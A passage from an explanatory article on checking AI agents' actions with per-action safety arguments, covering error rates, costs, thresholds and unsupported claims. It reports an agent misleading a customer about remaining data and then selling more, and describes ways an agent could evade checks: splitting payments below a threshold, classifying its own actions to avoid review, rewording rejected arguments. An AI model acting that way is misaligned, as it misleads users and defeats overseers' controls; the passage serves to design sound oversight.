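| The benchmark's own score | 231 |
| 19 rules applied to the complete log | 391 |
| Whether certain claims and purchases had support | 401 |
| A model trained to predict failure from the early part of a run | 407 |

The support check most resembles a per-action argument. It caught a run in which the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold them more data for $2. The sale broke no rule on the list. But the support check missed most of the runs the other checks flagged, partly because it covered only two kinds of claim. Huang used simple versions of each method, so the figures show how different checks can complement one another rather than how accurate each one is. The 49 unflagged runs may contain failures that none of the checks looked for.

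A gate also cannot enforce a duty to act, because refusing tool calls cannot make an agent do something. Huang's example is a rule that the agent must run a diagnostic after every repair. A company could refuse the next repair until the agent has run the diagnostic, but that wouldn't help if the agent had no further repairs to make.

For long tasks, the agent could therefore submit an argument for its plan as well as for individual actions, and submit a new one whenever the plan changes. People may also be better at judging plans than individual actions, since Claude Code users reject far more plans than permission prompts.

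### How errors accumulate

A small error rate becomes a large risk over many actions. If 0.1% of an agent's actions are wrong acceptances, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 actions is 63%:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

The rate at which harmful actions get past the checker depends on the agent as well as the checker. If one in 100 proposed actions is harmful and the checker misses one in ten of those, about one in 1,000 proposed actions will be harmful and still be approved.

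Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a faulty template may fail repeatedly in the same circumstances. The average is still one wrong acceptance per 1,000 actions, but a company might see none for months and then a dozen in a day. A period without wrong acceptances is therefore weak evidence that the templates are sound.

Huang's rule for combining risks is that the chance of at least one thing going wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the risks are not independent. For 1,000 actions at 0.1% each, the sum is 100%, so the rule gives no useful limit. To keep the total at most 1%, the limit for each action would have to be 0.001%. Showing that the system meets this limit with 95% confidence from tests alone would take about 300,000 independent test actions without a single wrong acceptance.

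The tests must actually be independent. In Huang's data, the agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call per message. If the 456 runs were independent, we could be 95% confident that the agent breaks this rule in fewer than 0.66% of runs. But the runs were 114 tasks repeated four times, and counting each task as one test raises the limit to 2.6%.

It is usually easier to make errors less harmful than to make them that rare. If the server keeps deleted branches for 30 days, most wrong acceptances are only a nuisance. Capping irreversible actions per hour would limit the damage a faulty template does before somebody suspends it.

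### Which actions are worth an argument

Arguments take time and money. No measurements have been published for complete per-action arguments, but other checks give some idea of the overhead. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If each argument took 20 seconds, 1,000 in a row would delay an agent by more than five and a half hours.

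An argument is worth its cost if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater. Suppose an argument costs 5 cents, one action in 1,000 of some type is harmful, and arguments would stop half of the harmful ones. The argument then pays for itself if a harmful action does more than $100 of damage:

$0.05 / (0.001 × 0.5) = $100

These numbers are invented, and the rate of harmful actions is hard to know in advance. The formula still shows why a safety argument is rarely worthwhile for reading a file but nearly always is for deleting a shared database. A company could require a safety argument whenever an action is irreversible, affects other people, sends data outside the company, or spends more than a set amount.

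A threshold creates an incentive to stay below it. If only payments over $500 need an argument, an agent could split a $1,200 payment into three of $400. The rule should therefore apply to the total over a task. A separate program should decide which actions need an argument, because an agent that classified its own actions could avoid the requirement altogether.

### When a claim stays unsupported

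Some claims will remain unsupported however long the agent looks for evidence. The user may have gone home, or the record may not exist. The agent should then try to make the action smaller or safer, roughly in this order:

1. Leave out the part in doubt, for example by deleting the 13 branches that are certainly merged.
2. Replace the action with a reversible one, such as moving the branches to an archive, and submit an argument for that.
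3. Ask somebody who can settle the claim, and do other work in the meantime.
4. Give up on the action and report what was missing.

The approver should not accept an action merely because a deadline has passed. For most deletions, keeping the branches for another week does no harm. But waiting can be harmful, as with cloud jobs that cost money every minute, so people should choose a safe fallback beforehand. The nuclear inspection robot has two fallbacks. If radiation exceeds one threshold, it slows down and continues its patrol, and if radiation exceeds a higher one, it stops and waits for somebody to retrieve it. In both states it ignores its operator's commands so that nobody can override the precaution in a hurry.

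The checker should also limit repeated attempts. If a bad argument has a 1% chance of passing and the agent can reword it 20 times, the chance that at least one version passes could be as high as 18%. Each new attempt should contain a new record, a smaller action or an answer to an open doubt, because rewording alone gives the approver no further reason to accept.
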